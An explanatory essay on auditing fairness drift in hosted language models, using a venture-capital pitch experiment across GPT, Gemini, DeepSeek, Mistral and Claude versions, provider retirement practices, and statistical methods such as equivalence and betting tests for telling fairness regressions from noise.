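Each request told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and described a start-up in a few sentences. The founder had built an AI tool for learning languages, had a working prototype and some early users, and was raising money to expand. The model had to answer in one line whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university changed between requests.

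The 36 names covered two genders and six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name was paired with each of six universities, giving 36 × 6 = 216 founder profiles. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented an elite education, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented a non-elite one in the same three countries. Facchini sent each profile to the model 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 calls.

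The first wave tested four models and the second tested six. The third also tested six, but on six different pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls. None of the calls had a system prompt, so the results apply to the models themselves, not to a chatbot app or the software a real fund might build.

The main measure was the elite premium, the extra money a model gave to founders from the three elite universities. Education is not a protected attribute, and investors may have economic reasons to favour founders with an elite education, so Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair. The study needed an effect that was large, present in all the models and important in practice. A large effect is easier to follow over time, but its persistence is less surprising if it was chosen because every model showed it.

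The education comparison is a proper paired test, because every name appears with both kinds of university. Gender and origin are harder to isolate, because replacing Pierre Thomas with Connor Smith, for example, changes the origin and everything else the two names might suggest. Facchini generated the names with GPT-4o and did not check how people perceive them.

### The same GPT-4.1 snapshot a year apart

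The only original model still available in September 2026 was gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot. Facchini reports the model's biases as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within the groups. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

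The table gives *d* for all nine effects. A positive figure means more money for the group named first.

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite vs non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman vs man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French vs White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese vs White American name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish vs White American name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
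| Latinx vs White American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma vs White American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese vs US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British vs US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Over the year, the elite premium shrank by about a fifth and the advantage for French names disappeared. Changes in the test's wording cannot explain this, because the prompt files from the two Septembers are byte-for-byte identical. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, meaning that differences at least this large would occur in about one in 200 comparisons if nothing had changed.

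The fall in the elite premium came from one pair of universities, Harvard and Utah. Harvard founders received €29,269 more than Utah founders in 2025 and €17,629 more in 2026, while the gap between the two British universities and the gap between the two Chinese universities each changed by less than €500. A smaller bonus for Harvard would also lower the average for US universities, which would shrink the apparent penalties for British and Chinese universities by about 0.16 each. Those penalties shrank by 0.11 and 0.15. Three of the nine changes may therefore reflect the same smaller bonus for Harvard, although Facchini treats the breakdown by country as exploratory.

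### Thousands of calls but only 36 names

Four of the nine changes (elite education, French names, Chinese universities and British universities) are statistically significant if every call counts as an independent observation. None of them was significant when Facchini applied a stricter test that grouped the calls by founder name.

The 5,400 calls contain very few names. GPT-4.1 answered 900 calls about French founders, but these used only six names, with 150 calls each. More calls with the same names would measure more precisely how the model treats Marie Martin, but not how it treats French founders with other names. This matters because the average amounts varied between names of the same gender and origin. In 2025, their standard deviation was €4,643, compared with the €2,677 that random variation between calls would produce.

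Testing nine effects at once requires even stronger evidence of a change. If nothing had changed, nine independent tests would still give at least one p-value below 0.05 more than a third of the time. The Holm correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.006, before any change counts as significant. The smallest was 0.015, for the French change, so none of the nine changes was significant after the correction.

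Failing this test is weak evidence that nothing changed. With 36 names and this correction, the audit could reliably detect only changes of about 0.23 or more in the elite premium and 0.34 to 0.47 or more in an origin effect. The observed changes were 0.10 in the elite premium and 0.30 in the effect for French names, so the audit would probably have missed them even if they were real.

The joint test can detect change that the single tests miss because several moderate changes add up, but it cannot show which effects changed. Its p-value may also be a little too small, because standard joint tests tend to find too many differences when the data contain only a few dozen groups. Facchini used a resampling method to correct for this in the single tests, but the joint result appears to come from the standard formula.

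The October run works like a control for the whole audit. The French effect moved by 0.07 in five weeks, compared with 0.30 over the previous year, and the elite premium moved by 0.01, compared with 0.10. These differences support a real change in at least some of the effects, though the effects for women and Latinx names moved about as much in five weeks as they had over the year. There was only one such run, however, and Facchini does not report a joint test for the five weeks, so it is unclear how often an unchanged GPT-4.1 would produce a p-value of 0.005.

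### What could have changed behind the name

Facchini interprets the result as version drift, a change in how OpenAI served the model, but the answers don't rule out that the company replaced the model itself. The script that ran that day in 2025 requested the right snapshot, but no record confirms which model answered. The script did not save the model's name from the reply, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far.

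Such a record was possible in principle. OpenAI describes a "system fingerprint" in its API responses that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings that produced an answer. The fingerprint changes when the auditor alters the request or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. Saved fingerprints from both Septembers could have shown whether something had changed on OpenAI's side, but not whether that change altered the bias.

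### Four models and their successors

For the product drift comparison, Facchini matched each original model with the one its developer offered in September 2026. The table shows the elite premium in *d* and in euros. A refusal to invest counts as €0.

| Original → successor | *d*, original | *d*, successor | Gap, original | Gap, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | €12,966 | €24,987 |
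| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which joined in 2026 and had no original, gave elite founders €36,709 more (*d* = 0.71).

The two measures can move in opposite directions. At Mistral, *d* more than doubled while the gap in euros fell, because the new model's amounts varied much less. Their standard deviation dropped from €106,000 to €39,000, so a slightly smaller gap became a much larger share of the variation:

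24,084 / 106,000 ≈ 0.23 and 19,691 / 39,000 ≈ 0.5.

Under the new model, the gap in euros between founders with and without an elite degree shrank slightly, though the change was small enough to be chance (p = 0.18). But *d* rose, meaning the degree better predicted who got more. With OpenAI's models, the gap in euros nearly doubled while *d* fell slightly, because GPT-5.6 Sol's amounts were about twice as spread out. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could call the same release better or worse, depending on which one they chose.

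### From how much to whether

The DeepSeek models often refused to invest, so education could affect both the decision and the amount. V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded €30,435 more. V4 Pro funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more.

The total gap is the sum of two parts:

gap = (difference in funding rate × average amount) + (average funding rate × difference in amount).

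The published figures imply an average investment of about €198,000 for V3.1 and €203,000 for V4 Pro. For V3.1 this gives

0.068 × €198,000 + 0.589 × €30,435 ≈ €13,500 + €17,900,

and for V4 Pro

0.335 × €203,000 + 0.739 × €9,403 ≈ €68,000 + €6,900.

The decision to invest thus accounted for a bit over two-fifths of the gap in the old model and about nine-tenths in the new one. An audit of only the amounts funded founders received would have shown that gap shrinking by more than two-thirds, even though the total gap had more than doubled.

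The amounts also cover only the requests that V4 Pro funded, which were about 91% of those from elite founders and 57% of the others. If the model rejected the requests it would have given the least money, leaving them out makes non-elite founders look better off than they are. Facchini therefore describes the gap among funded founders but does not treat it as an effect of education.

### How much of the difference is the new model?

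In all four pairs, the successor's nine effects differed from the original's in a joint test. After correction for all 36 comparisons, the change in the elite premium was statistically significant only for DeepSeek.

For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini tested the original model in 2025 and its successor in 2026, so other changes during that year could have contributed to the differences. GPT-4.1's results show how much this can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite gap in 2026 was about €8,000 larger than GPT-4.1's in 2025, but €12,000 larger than GPT-4.1's on the same day in 2026, because GPT-4.1's own gap had shrunk. This same-day comparison is the only one of the four that avoids the problem, and its result is uncertain, with p = 0.024 by itself and 0.60 after the correction.

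The settings also differed. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, and users cannot switch this off. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 for every model that accepted a temperature setting, but Claude did not accept one. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and according to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed it from the October version of its API. An auditor who fixed the temperature in an early wave may therefore be unable to do so in a later one.

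Unlike education, gender is a protected attribute. Across the three waves, all 16 runs of the language-tool pitch gave female founders more money, with *d* between 0.07 and 0.54. This advantage was larger in the successor model in three of the four pairs. DeepSeek's rose from 0.19 to 0.54, a change that also remained significant after the correction, while OpenAI's fell from 0.22 to 0.15 on the same day. Facchini did not design the audit to find out why.

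### Five weeks later

In October, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the newer Mistral model gave nearly the same elite premium as in September. Claude Fable 5.1's premium increased, even though the model name, the auditing script and the settings had all stayed the same. Its *d* rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap in euros almost doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. The increase also held under the stricter test by founder name. The model invested exactly €420,000 in 4.7% of cases in September and in 28.2% in October.

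Rounds of calls became about ten times faster on average partway through the October run. The first five took 48 minutes and the remaining twenty took 18. The speedup might reflect a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. Anthropic tells customers that when a previously stable model name behaves differently, an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". But Facchini found no document recording such an update between the two runs.

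GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, though the change was not significant by founder name. Its premium had also varied within a single day, from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second half. The model gave only 17 different amounts in 5,400 answers, so a small shift from one common amount to another could move the average noticeably.

Claude's *d* changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's elite premium had in a year. Either providers sometimes change a served model's behaviour within weeks, or some models vary a lot from run to run. Facchini retested each model only once, so Claude's jump could have either cause. Finding out which would require repeating the whole audit several times in quick succession.

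### Six pitches instead of one

Every result so far came from a pitch for the same start-up. In the third wave, Facchini added five more pitches, in which the founder was building one of the following: delivery-routing software, a bookkeeping tool, energy-saving sensors for buildings, a physiotherapy app or a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The rest of the pitch stayed almost the same. Six models and six pitches made 36 combinations.

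The elite premium appeared in 33 of them after correction. The three exceptions were all from GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave elite founders no advantage on the energy sensors (*d* = −0.01). One of the three narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051), so the count could easily have been 34. With a test that did not assume a direction in advance, the count is 32.

The plan for this part was to measure only the amounts that funded founders received. That measure also gives 33 by founder name, but one exception is now DeepSeek V4 Pro's result for the physiotherapy app pitch, where *d* was 0.03. The model still favoured elite founders on that pitch, but mostly by funding them more often.

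The size of the premium varied considerably. For Mistral's model, the largest was 2.7 times the smallest, and the gap between them was wider than the difference in *d* between Mistral's old and new models. An auditor who changed the pitch between waves could mistake the effect of the new pitch for the effect of a new model version. But the pitches always ran in the same order, so some of the variation may have come from changes in the models during the two days.

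Some answers also broke the required format, and how an auditor handles these can bias the result. Claude produced 162 such answers in the third wave, at a rate of 0.73% for minority names and 0.27% for the others, so discarding them would have removed minority founders from the sample at a higher rate. Facchini instead used a fixed rule to recover every answer, as Chen and colleagues had done with GPT-4's reformatted code in 2023. Discarding the answers would have changed *d* by no more than 0.007.

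### Retirements and redirected names

To find out what providers promise about such changes, Facchini read the documentation and contracts of the five developers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. One person classified the 43 passages in the analysis, with help from a language model.

Together AI withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 from its standard service on May 14, 2026. Mistral retired its original model on May 31, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, after which nobody can repeat the one-year comparison in the same way. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a retired model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an auditor with enough hardware can still run V3.1.

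Google began redirecting Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash between the second and third waves, only eight weeks after releasing 3.7. Facchini noticed and requested 3.8 by name. Its premium was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for 3.7 in September. An auditor who kept using the old name might have concluded that the old model's bias had increased by about half.

Facchini writes that the redirection appears in Google's changelog but not in the model's response. But none of the October calls used the old name, so the audit does not show which model name the response to such a call would contain.

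### Notice periods

OpenAI and Mistral both publish minimum notice periods for retiring models, and Facchini found that neither company met its own for the audited models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It announced GPT-4.1's October 14, 2026 shutdown three months ahead and gave no reason. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* also sets a six-month period, but on February 27, 2026, the company announced that it would retire its 2024 model about three months later.

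Two cases are too few to show that providers routinely break these promises. On the same page, OpenAI lists GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1 with the full six months. Facchini read the documents in October, and if Mistral lengthened the period between February and then, it may have followed the rule in force at the time.

In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised on its *Model Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice before retiring publicly released models, except the Claude 1 family. The minimum is now 60 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on the 2024 list, got 76 days' notice in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 in November 2026. Anthropic also lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.1 that date is September 1, 2027, so an audit run in September 2026 could precede the model's retirement by almost a year.

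These promises are in documentation that the companies can edit. In the contracts, Facchini found no clause guaranteeing that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes to it. Every contract lets the provider change or discontinue the service, and Google's terms let it discontinue an API at any time without liability. The analysis covers only public terms, so a large customer may have negotiated better terms.

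Companies also tend to publish the date when they retire a model, but not when they change how they serve it. One exception is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic redeployed on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and the same weights. Mistral promises not to silently update generally available models, but warns that customers who use an alias may still get silent updates.

### The theory of evidence anchoring

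Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of when an old audit still counts as evidence. Under this theory, the answer depends partly on whether the bias is specific to one model or shared by a whole class of models, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation accountable for the decisions controls changes to the model or an outside provider does.

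When a provider controls the model and the bias is shared across the class of models, the theory predicts that the bias will persist after the evidence for it is out of date. A fund could switch from DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro and still favour elite founders, but its audit of V3.1 would be wrong about the size of the bias and mostly wrong about where it occurs. Facchini adds that neither the fund nor its regulator could tell from the audit or the model's answers that the evidence was out of date. The fund would then be using an audit of its old model to account for the new one.

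This matters where the law treats an audit as valid for a fixed time. In New York City, employers can rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini proposes either that auditors test a provider's successive models as a class, or that providers keep versions stable, announce changes and identify the model in every response.

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, which is strong evidence that this bias persists, as the theory predicts. It is less clear that shared training data is the cause. The pitch was only about 60 words long and contained no business figures, so the university was one of the few clues to the founder's ability. Any investor with so little information might favour Harvard over Utah, and every model might do the same for that reason. An audit with detailed business plans would test whether the premium remains when the models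 have better evidence.

The results support much weaker conclusions about ethnic origin. GPT-4.1's premium for French names disappeared even though the model's name stayed the same. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name reversed the direction of at least one origin effect, though only small effects reversed. The audit cannot reliably measure origin bias in one model, so it cannot show that such a bias belongs to the class.

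The claim that evidence expires is easier to confirm than it looks, because Facchini predicted only that the effects would differ between dates and between models, in any direction and by any amount. With thousands of calls and nine effects, some difference between two separately trained models is almost certain. DeepSeek's shift to the funding decision is a serious reason to discard an old audit, but Mistral's change in euros probably is not.

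The expiry is also not always as hard to see as the theory assumes. OpenAI emails customers who use a model it plans to retire, and provides a shutdown date that their software can look up automatically. Google added similar information for some models in January 2026. An outside auditor may not receive the emails, and these notices don't cover changes in how the provider serves a model. The theory therefore fits version drift better than planned retirements.

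The 2025 run was originally meant to test whether a founder's characteristics affect investment decisions. Facchini developed the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two waves of data, in September 2025 and September 2026, and describes those results as consistent with the theory but not a confirmation of it. Only the prediction that the elite premium would appear on every pitch was made before the data that tested it were collected. It was in a plan dated October 18, 2026, and held in 33 of 36 cases. The prediction that audit evidence expires has not yet been tested on data collected after it was made.

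## Telling a fairness regression from noise

GPT-4.1's premium for elite founders fell by about a fifth in a year, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose by about a quarter in five weeks. Neither change alone shows that the model had started to treat founders differently, because a comparison of two versions can be wrong in ways that don't affect a single audit wave.

### Running the old version beside the new one

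Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare an updated model with the model it replaced, which they keep unchanged, or "frozen". Both models judge the same people in each reporting period, such as a month. For each model, the auditor calculates the gap between two groups, for example the difference in the share of qualified applicants it accepts. The change in disparity is

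*D* = (1/*T*) × Σ (|*u*ₜ| − |*f*ₜ|),

where *u*ₜ and *f*ₜ are the gaps of the updated and frozen models in period *t*, and *T* is the number of periods. If the updated model's gap is 5 points against the frozen model's 3 in one month, and 3 against 4 in the next, *D* is (2 − 1)/2, or half a point.

The frozen model shows what would have happened without the update. A gap can grow because different people start applying, even if the model hasn't changed. In that case the frozen model's gap grows too, so the subtraction removes the effect. This only works while the old version still runs.

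Using the same people for both versions usually reduces the noise as well. In the invented example from the start, a surcharge rose by €15 between two independent samples, and the rise had a standard error of about €14. Suppose the auditor instead sends the same drivers to both versions. Each average still has a standard error of €10, but the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error is then

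√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) = √40 ≈ €6,

and a rise of €15 is no longer easy to put down to chance.

Agreement between the two models' predictions can lower or raise the variance of *D*, depending on whether both models favour the same group. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, it roughly halved the variance when they did, but raised it by half when the update reversed which group did better.

### A five-point increase that looks like three

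Suppose the frozen model accepts 50% of qualified applicants in both groups, while the updated model accepts 55% in the smaller group and 50% in the larger one, so the gap has grown from zero to 5 points. An auditor who tests 500 qualified applicants from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger one will on average estimate an increase of only 3.05 points.

The error comes from taking absolute values. The frozen model's true gap is zero, but its gap in any one sample has a standard error of √(0.25/500 + 0.25/2,000), or 2.5 points. Some samples show a gap of +2 and others −2, and these would cancel out if the auditor kept the signs. Without the signs, both count as 2, and the average comes to 1.99 points. The updated model's gap of 5 points is two standard errors from zero, so its sign rarely flips and the average overestimate is just 0.04. The auditor therefore subtracts too much:

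(5 + 0.04) − (0 + 1.99) = 3.05.

Smaller samples make this much worse. The table gives averages in percentage points for the same two models.

| Qualified applicants tested, smaller and larger group | Overestimate of the frozen gap | Overestimate of the updated gap | Average estimate of the 5-point increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
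| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 3.05 |

Averaging over more periods does not reduce the bias, because it is the same in every period. With ten periods instead of one, the spread of the estimates falls to 32% of its original size, but they still centre on the wrong value, 3.05. Testing more people within each period reduces the bias, as the table shows.

The same arithmetic makes improvements look smaller than they are. If an update closed a true gap of 5 points, the auditor would on average see the gap shrink by about 3 points.

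An auditor can avoid the problem by keeping the sign of the gap. The Italian audits subtracted the Milan price from the Naples price, and Facchini subtracted the non-elite average from the elite one, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. The face analysis audits reported the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, which has the upward bias because chance partly determines which groups come out best and worst. But signed gaps can mislead too. If a model goes from favouring men by 5 points to favouring women by 5, the signed gap falls by 10 points although the disparity is as large as before.

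Reporting each group's own rate alongside the gap is therefore safer. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, models used US census records from 29 states to predict whether people had jobs. Updating the models narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points over the same periods. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap widened by 0.53 points, even though the predictions were the same.

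### More verdicts and more mistakes

Ceross and Zhu classify each estimated change using a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true change in 95 of 100 repeated audits. They declare an increase if the whole interval lies above +0.5 percentage points and a reduction if it lies below −0.5. If it lies between those limits, they count the change as too small to matter, and otherwise they call the result inconclusive.

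They compared two common ways to calculate the interval. Both start with a bootstrap, in which a computer draws 10,000 random samples from the audit data, allowing cases to repeat within a sample, and recalculates *D* for each. A percentile interval is the middle 95% of the results. A basic interval is the mirror image of that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is 2.0 and the percentile interval runs from 0.2 to 3.2, the basic interval runs from 0.8 to 3.8. Only the basic interval lies entirely above 0.5, so only an auditor who used it would declare an increase.

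The researchers simulated 20 histories of a model updated at fixed intervals and audited each history 100 times, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. Because they built the simulation, they had a close approximation of the true change.

| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct verdicts | False reductions | False increases | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 0 | 3 | 1,919 |
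| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 13 | 30 | 1,581 |

Switching to the basic interval raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Among audits that reached a verdict, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. The 13 false reductions are the most worrying errors, because a company could cite them as proof that an update made its system fairer. In one audit, the basic interval narrowly indicated a reduction although the true gap had grown by 2.1 points.

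The percentile method isn't always better, however. In the five-point example, its intervals contained the true increase in only 12% of simulated audits, compared with 69% for the basic method. It correctly declared an increase in 58% of them, compared with 90% for the basic method, and neither method made a wrong declaration. Both methods often detected the increase with an interval that missed its true value of 5, because such an interval can still lie above 0.5.

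These simulations used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot, and Ceross and Zhu picked this setting partly because of earlier results. The exact error rates won't carry over to language models. But an auditor who calculates several intervals and reports the most decisive one will make more errors in any setting, so auditors need to settle on a method before they see the results, preferably after testing it on simulated data that resemble the audit data.

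### Why "no significant change" is not a pass

Suppose a company replaces a model, repeats its fairness test and finds no statistically significant change. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the test was too small to detect one. Treating that result as a pass also rewards weak audits, because the fewer cases a company tests, the less likely it is to detect a real change.

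An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the auditor sets a decision margin, the largest change that would still count as no real change. The auditor then assumes that the true change is at least that large, in either direction, and passes the new version only if the data contradict this. To check, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and sees whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each limit of the margin, each with a 5% error rate. Drug regulators have long used this method to check that two versions of a medicine have the same effect.

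*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes three verdicts for fairness audits. A system passes if the interval is entirely within the margin and fails if it is entirely outside. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is insufficient information, and the auditor needs more data. The table applies these verdicts to invented changes in an insurance surcharge, with a margin of €10.

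| Change in surcharge | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | €14 | −€8 to €38 | No | Insufficient information |
| €15 | €6 | €5 to €25 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| €15 | €2 | €12 to €18 | Yes | Fail |
| €3 | €1 | €1 to €5 | Yes | Pass |
| €1 | €3 | −€4 to €6 | No | Pass |

A change can pass even if it is statistically significant, and a non-significant result can be inconclusive. An auditor who only wants to rule out a fairness regression can ignore the interval's lower limit and check whether its upper limit is below €10. This is a non-inferiority test.

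The number of cases an auditor needs to reach a verdict roughly quadruples when the distance between the true change and the margin halves. Many audits will therefore end without a verdict if the margin is only slightly larger than the change the auditor expects.

Someone still has to choose the margin, and almost any system will pass if the margin is wide enough. A margin based on a legal limit, the harm a given difference would do, or the measured noise in the system is easier to defend than a round number. It also has to be set before the auditor sees the results. An auditor who sets a margin of €15 after seeing an interval of −€4 to €12 already knows the system will pass, so the comparison doesn't test anything.

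Researchers who have not set a margin can still report the largest change their data cannot rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results, though the bounds are sometimes weak. In one replication with 33 observations, the estimated difference was only 0.08 standard deviations, but the data could not rule out differences of up to 0.43, so the paper rightly treats the result as inconclusive. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) derives bounds that remain statistically valid when the margin depends on the data. Even with such bounds, someone would have to decide whether a change of that size is acceptable to the people it affects.

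### The margin and the verdict on 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker applied the three verdicts to car insurance prices in Illinois, using quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The 34 insurers all quoted for the same woman, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only her address changed, across 923 zip codes. In the 104 zip codes where most residents belonged to minorities, the average premium was $482, 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere, although the average cost of claims was only 12% higher.

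The researchers estimated each insurer's price gap after adjusting for local claims costs and for whether the address was in Chicago. The remaining gaps ranged from $34 to $158 a year. An insurer passed if its gap was within two limits. The stricter limit, from a draft Colorado rule for life insurance, was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The looser one, from a standard used in US employment law, required the ratio of the two groups' prices to be between 0.80 and 1.25.

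All 34 insurers failed. Even the lowest interval in the study implies a gap of about $28, so every insurer was clearly over the 5% limit. Huang and Hooker also write that none of the intervals approached the looser limit, but their results contradict this. Under that limit alone, 17 insurers would have passed, 9 would have failed and 8, including both State Farm companies, would have had insufficient information. With the same prices and statistics, the number of insurers that pass is therefore either 0 or 17, depending on the limit.

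The data compare areas, as the British regulator's study did, so a fail here does not mean that an insurer charged two neighbours different prices. The claims figure for each area is an aggregate from 2012 to 2014 rather than each insurer's own, which is why the insurance industry disputed ProPublica's analysis. Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration of the method, and they tested only one date. An auditor can apply the same three verdicts to the change between two dates if they set a margin for the change as well as for the gap.

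### When a price has no randomness

Insurance prices also raise a problem with the standard error itself. An insurer's formula normally returns the same price every time it receives the same profile. The differences between these prices and the auditor's model therefore come from parts of the formula that a simple model cannot reproduce, such as a special rate for one district. The usual standard error calculation treats these differences as random.

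The uncertainty comes from the choice of test cases, because different drivers or addresses would have given a somewhat different average gap. Facchini grouped calls by founder name for a similar reason. Testing every customer an insurer has would leave no sampling error.

The usual formula goes wrong when the unexplained part is larger in one group than in the other. Suppose the auditor's model misses the true price by about $90 in the 104 minority zip codes and by about $60 in the other 819. The usual formula pools the two and, leaving the other variables aside, gives a standard error of $6.67 for the price gap. Using each group's own spread gives

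√(90²/104 + 60²/819) ≈ $9.07.

If the model instead missed by $40 in the minority zip codes, the usual formula would give $6.05 and the corrected one $4.45. The usual formula can be too high or too low, so the auditor can't correct it by adding a safety factor.

Huang and Hooker use a general version of this correction, called a sandwich estimator, which weights each case by the size of its prediction error. For the Illinois insurers, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. The price gaps were so large that the correction didn't change any of the conclusions.

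In a second test, the researchers checked whether the measure of local risk was a proxy for race by comparing its estimated effect on the price with and without a variable for minority zip codes. The standard method treats the two estimates as independent, but both use the same prices, so they rise and fall together. Accounting for this made the standard error of the change 92% smaller on average. The corrected method found a significant change at all 34 insurers, while the standard method found none. At 16 insurers, the effect changed by more than 10%, the threshold the researchers had chosen for flagging an insurer.

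An auditor who tests two versions of a pricing system on the same drivers but mistakenly treats the results as independent may overlook a fairness regression.

### Looking again every month

An auditor who follows a hosted model will run more than two waves. Suppose the model is fair and the auditor tests it monthly with new data, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing accumulating data every week and stopping at the first significant result also raises the chance of a false alarm.

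A simple remedy is to make each test stricter than the one before, for instance by halving the threshold every time. The first test needs a p-value below 2.5%, the second below 1.25%, and the tenth below 0.005%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm under 5%, but the later tests can miss even large disparities.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a method that lets the auditor look after every single case. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets that the system favours one group. Each round compares a decision about someone from group 0 with a decision about someone from group 1, and the gambler's wealth changes according to

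*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ × (*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)).

Here *K*ₜ is the wealth after round *t*, and *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the model's outputs for the two people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stake *λ*ₜ lies between −½ and ½, and the gambler sets it using only earlier rounds. A negative stake is a bet on the other group. The auditor declares the system unfair once the wealth reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, this threshold is €20.

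Suppose a model accepts (1) or rejects (0) job applicants, and the stake stays at ½. If the model accepts the applicant from group 0 and rejects the one from group 1, the wealth grows by half, and if it does the opposite, the wealth halves. If both applicants get the same answer, nothing changes. Suppose the model treats the two applicants differently in eleven pairs and favours group 0 in all but the third. The wealth goes from €1 to €1.50, €2.25, €1.13, €1.69, €2.53, €3.80, €5.70, €8.54, €12.81, €19.22 and €28.83. The auditor can stop at the eleventh pair, when the wealth passes €20.

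If the model is fair, each disagreement is equally likely to multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.5, so expected wealth stays the same. A gambler who starts with €1 then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching €20, however long the game lasts, according to Ville's inequality (1939). This limit holds however often the auditor checks the results, so the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop.

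In return, the auditor needs stronger evidence. An ordinary one-sided sign test would have been significant after the eighth disagreement (p = 0.035), when the gambler had only €8.54. But that p-value holds only if the auditor had planned to stop after exactly eight disagreements. Halving the gap also roughly quadruples the expected number of rounds needed to detect it.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeated ordinary tests sometimes flagged unfair models sooner, but only in set-ups where they also flagged fair models more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test detected the change and kept its false alarms within the chosen limit. It may still miss a disparity that appears with one release and disappears with the next, because it needs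 time to accumulate evidence.

The method also has a version with a tolerance. The gambler splits the money between two bets, one that group 0's advantage exceeds the tolerance and one that group 1's does. The auditor raises an alarm if either bet grows to 40 times its starting stake. Even this version can't show that a system is fair, because a gambler who hasn't won may not have played for long enough.

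An alarm from this test means a disparity exists, but the disparity may have existed long before the latest update. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts the betting method to compare two versions directly. Each prompt goes to both versions, the answers are scored, and a small neural network chooses bets on a difference between the scores. The researchers removed the safety training from three open models. Even for the altered versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, their test detected the difference almost 80% of the time, and it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between identical models. The scores measured toxicity and, in a second study, translation quality. Nobody has shown how many prompts the test would need to detect a change in the gap between two groups, which is usually much smaller than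 the effect of removing a model's safety training.

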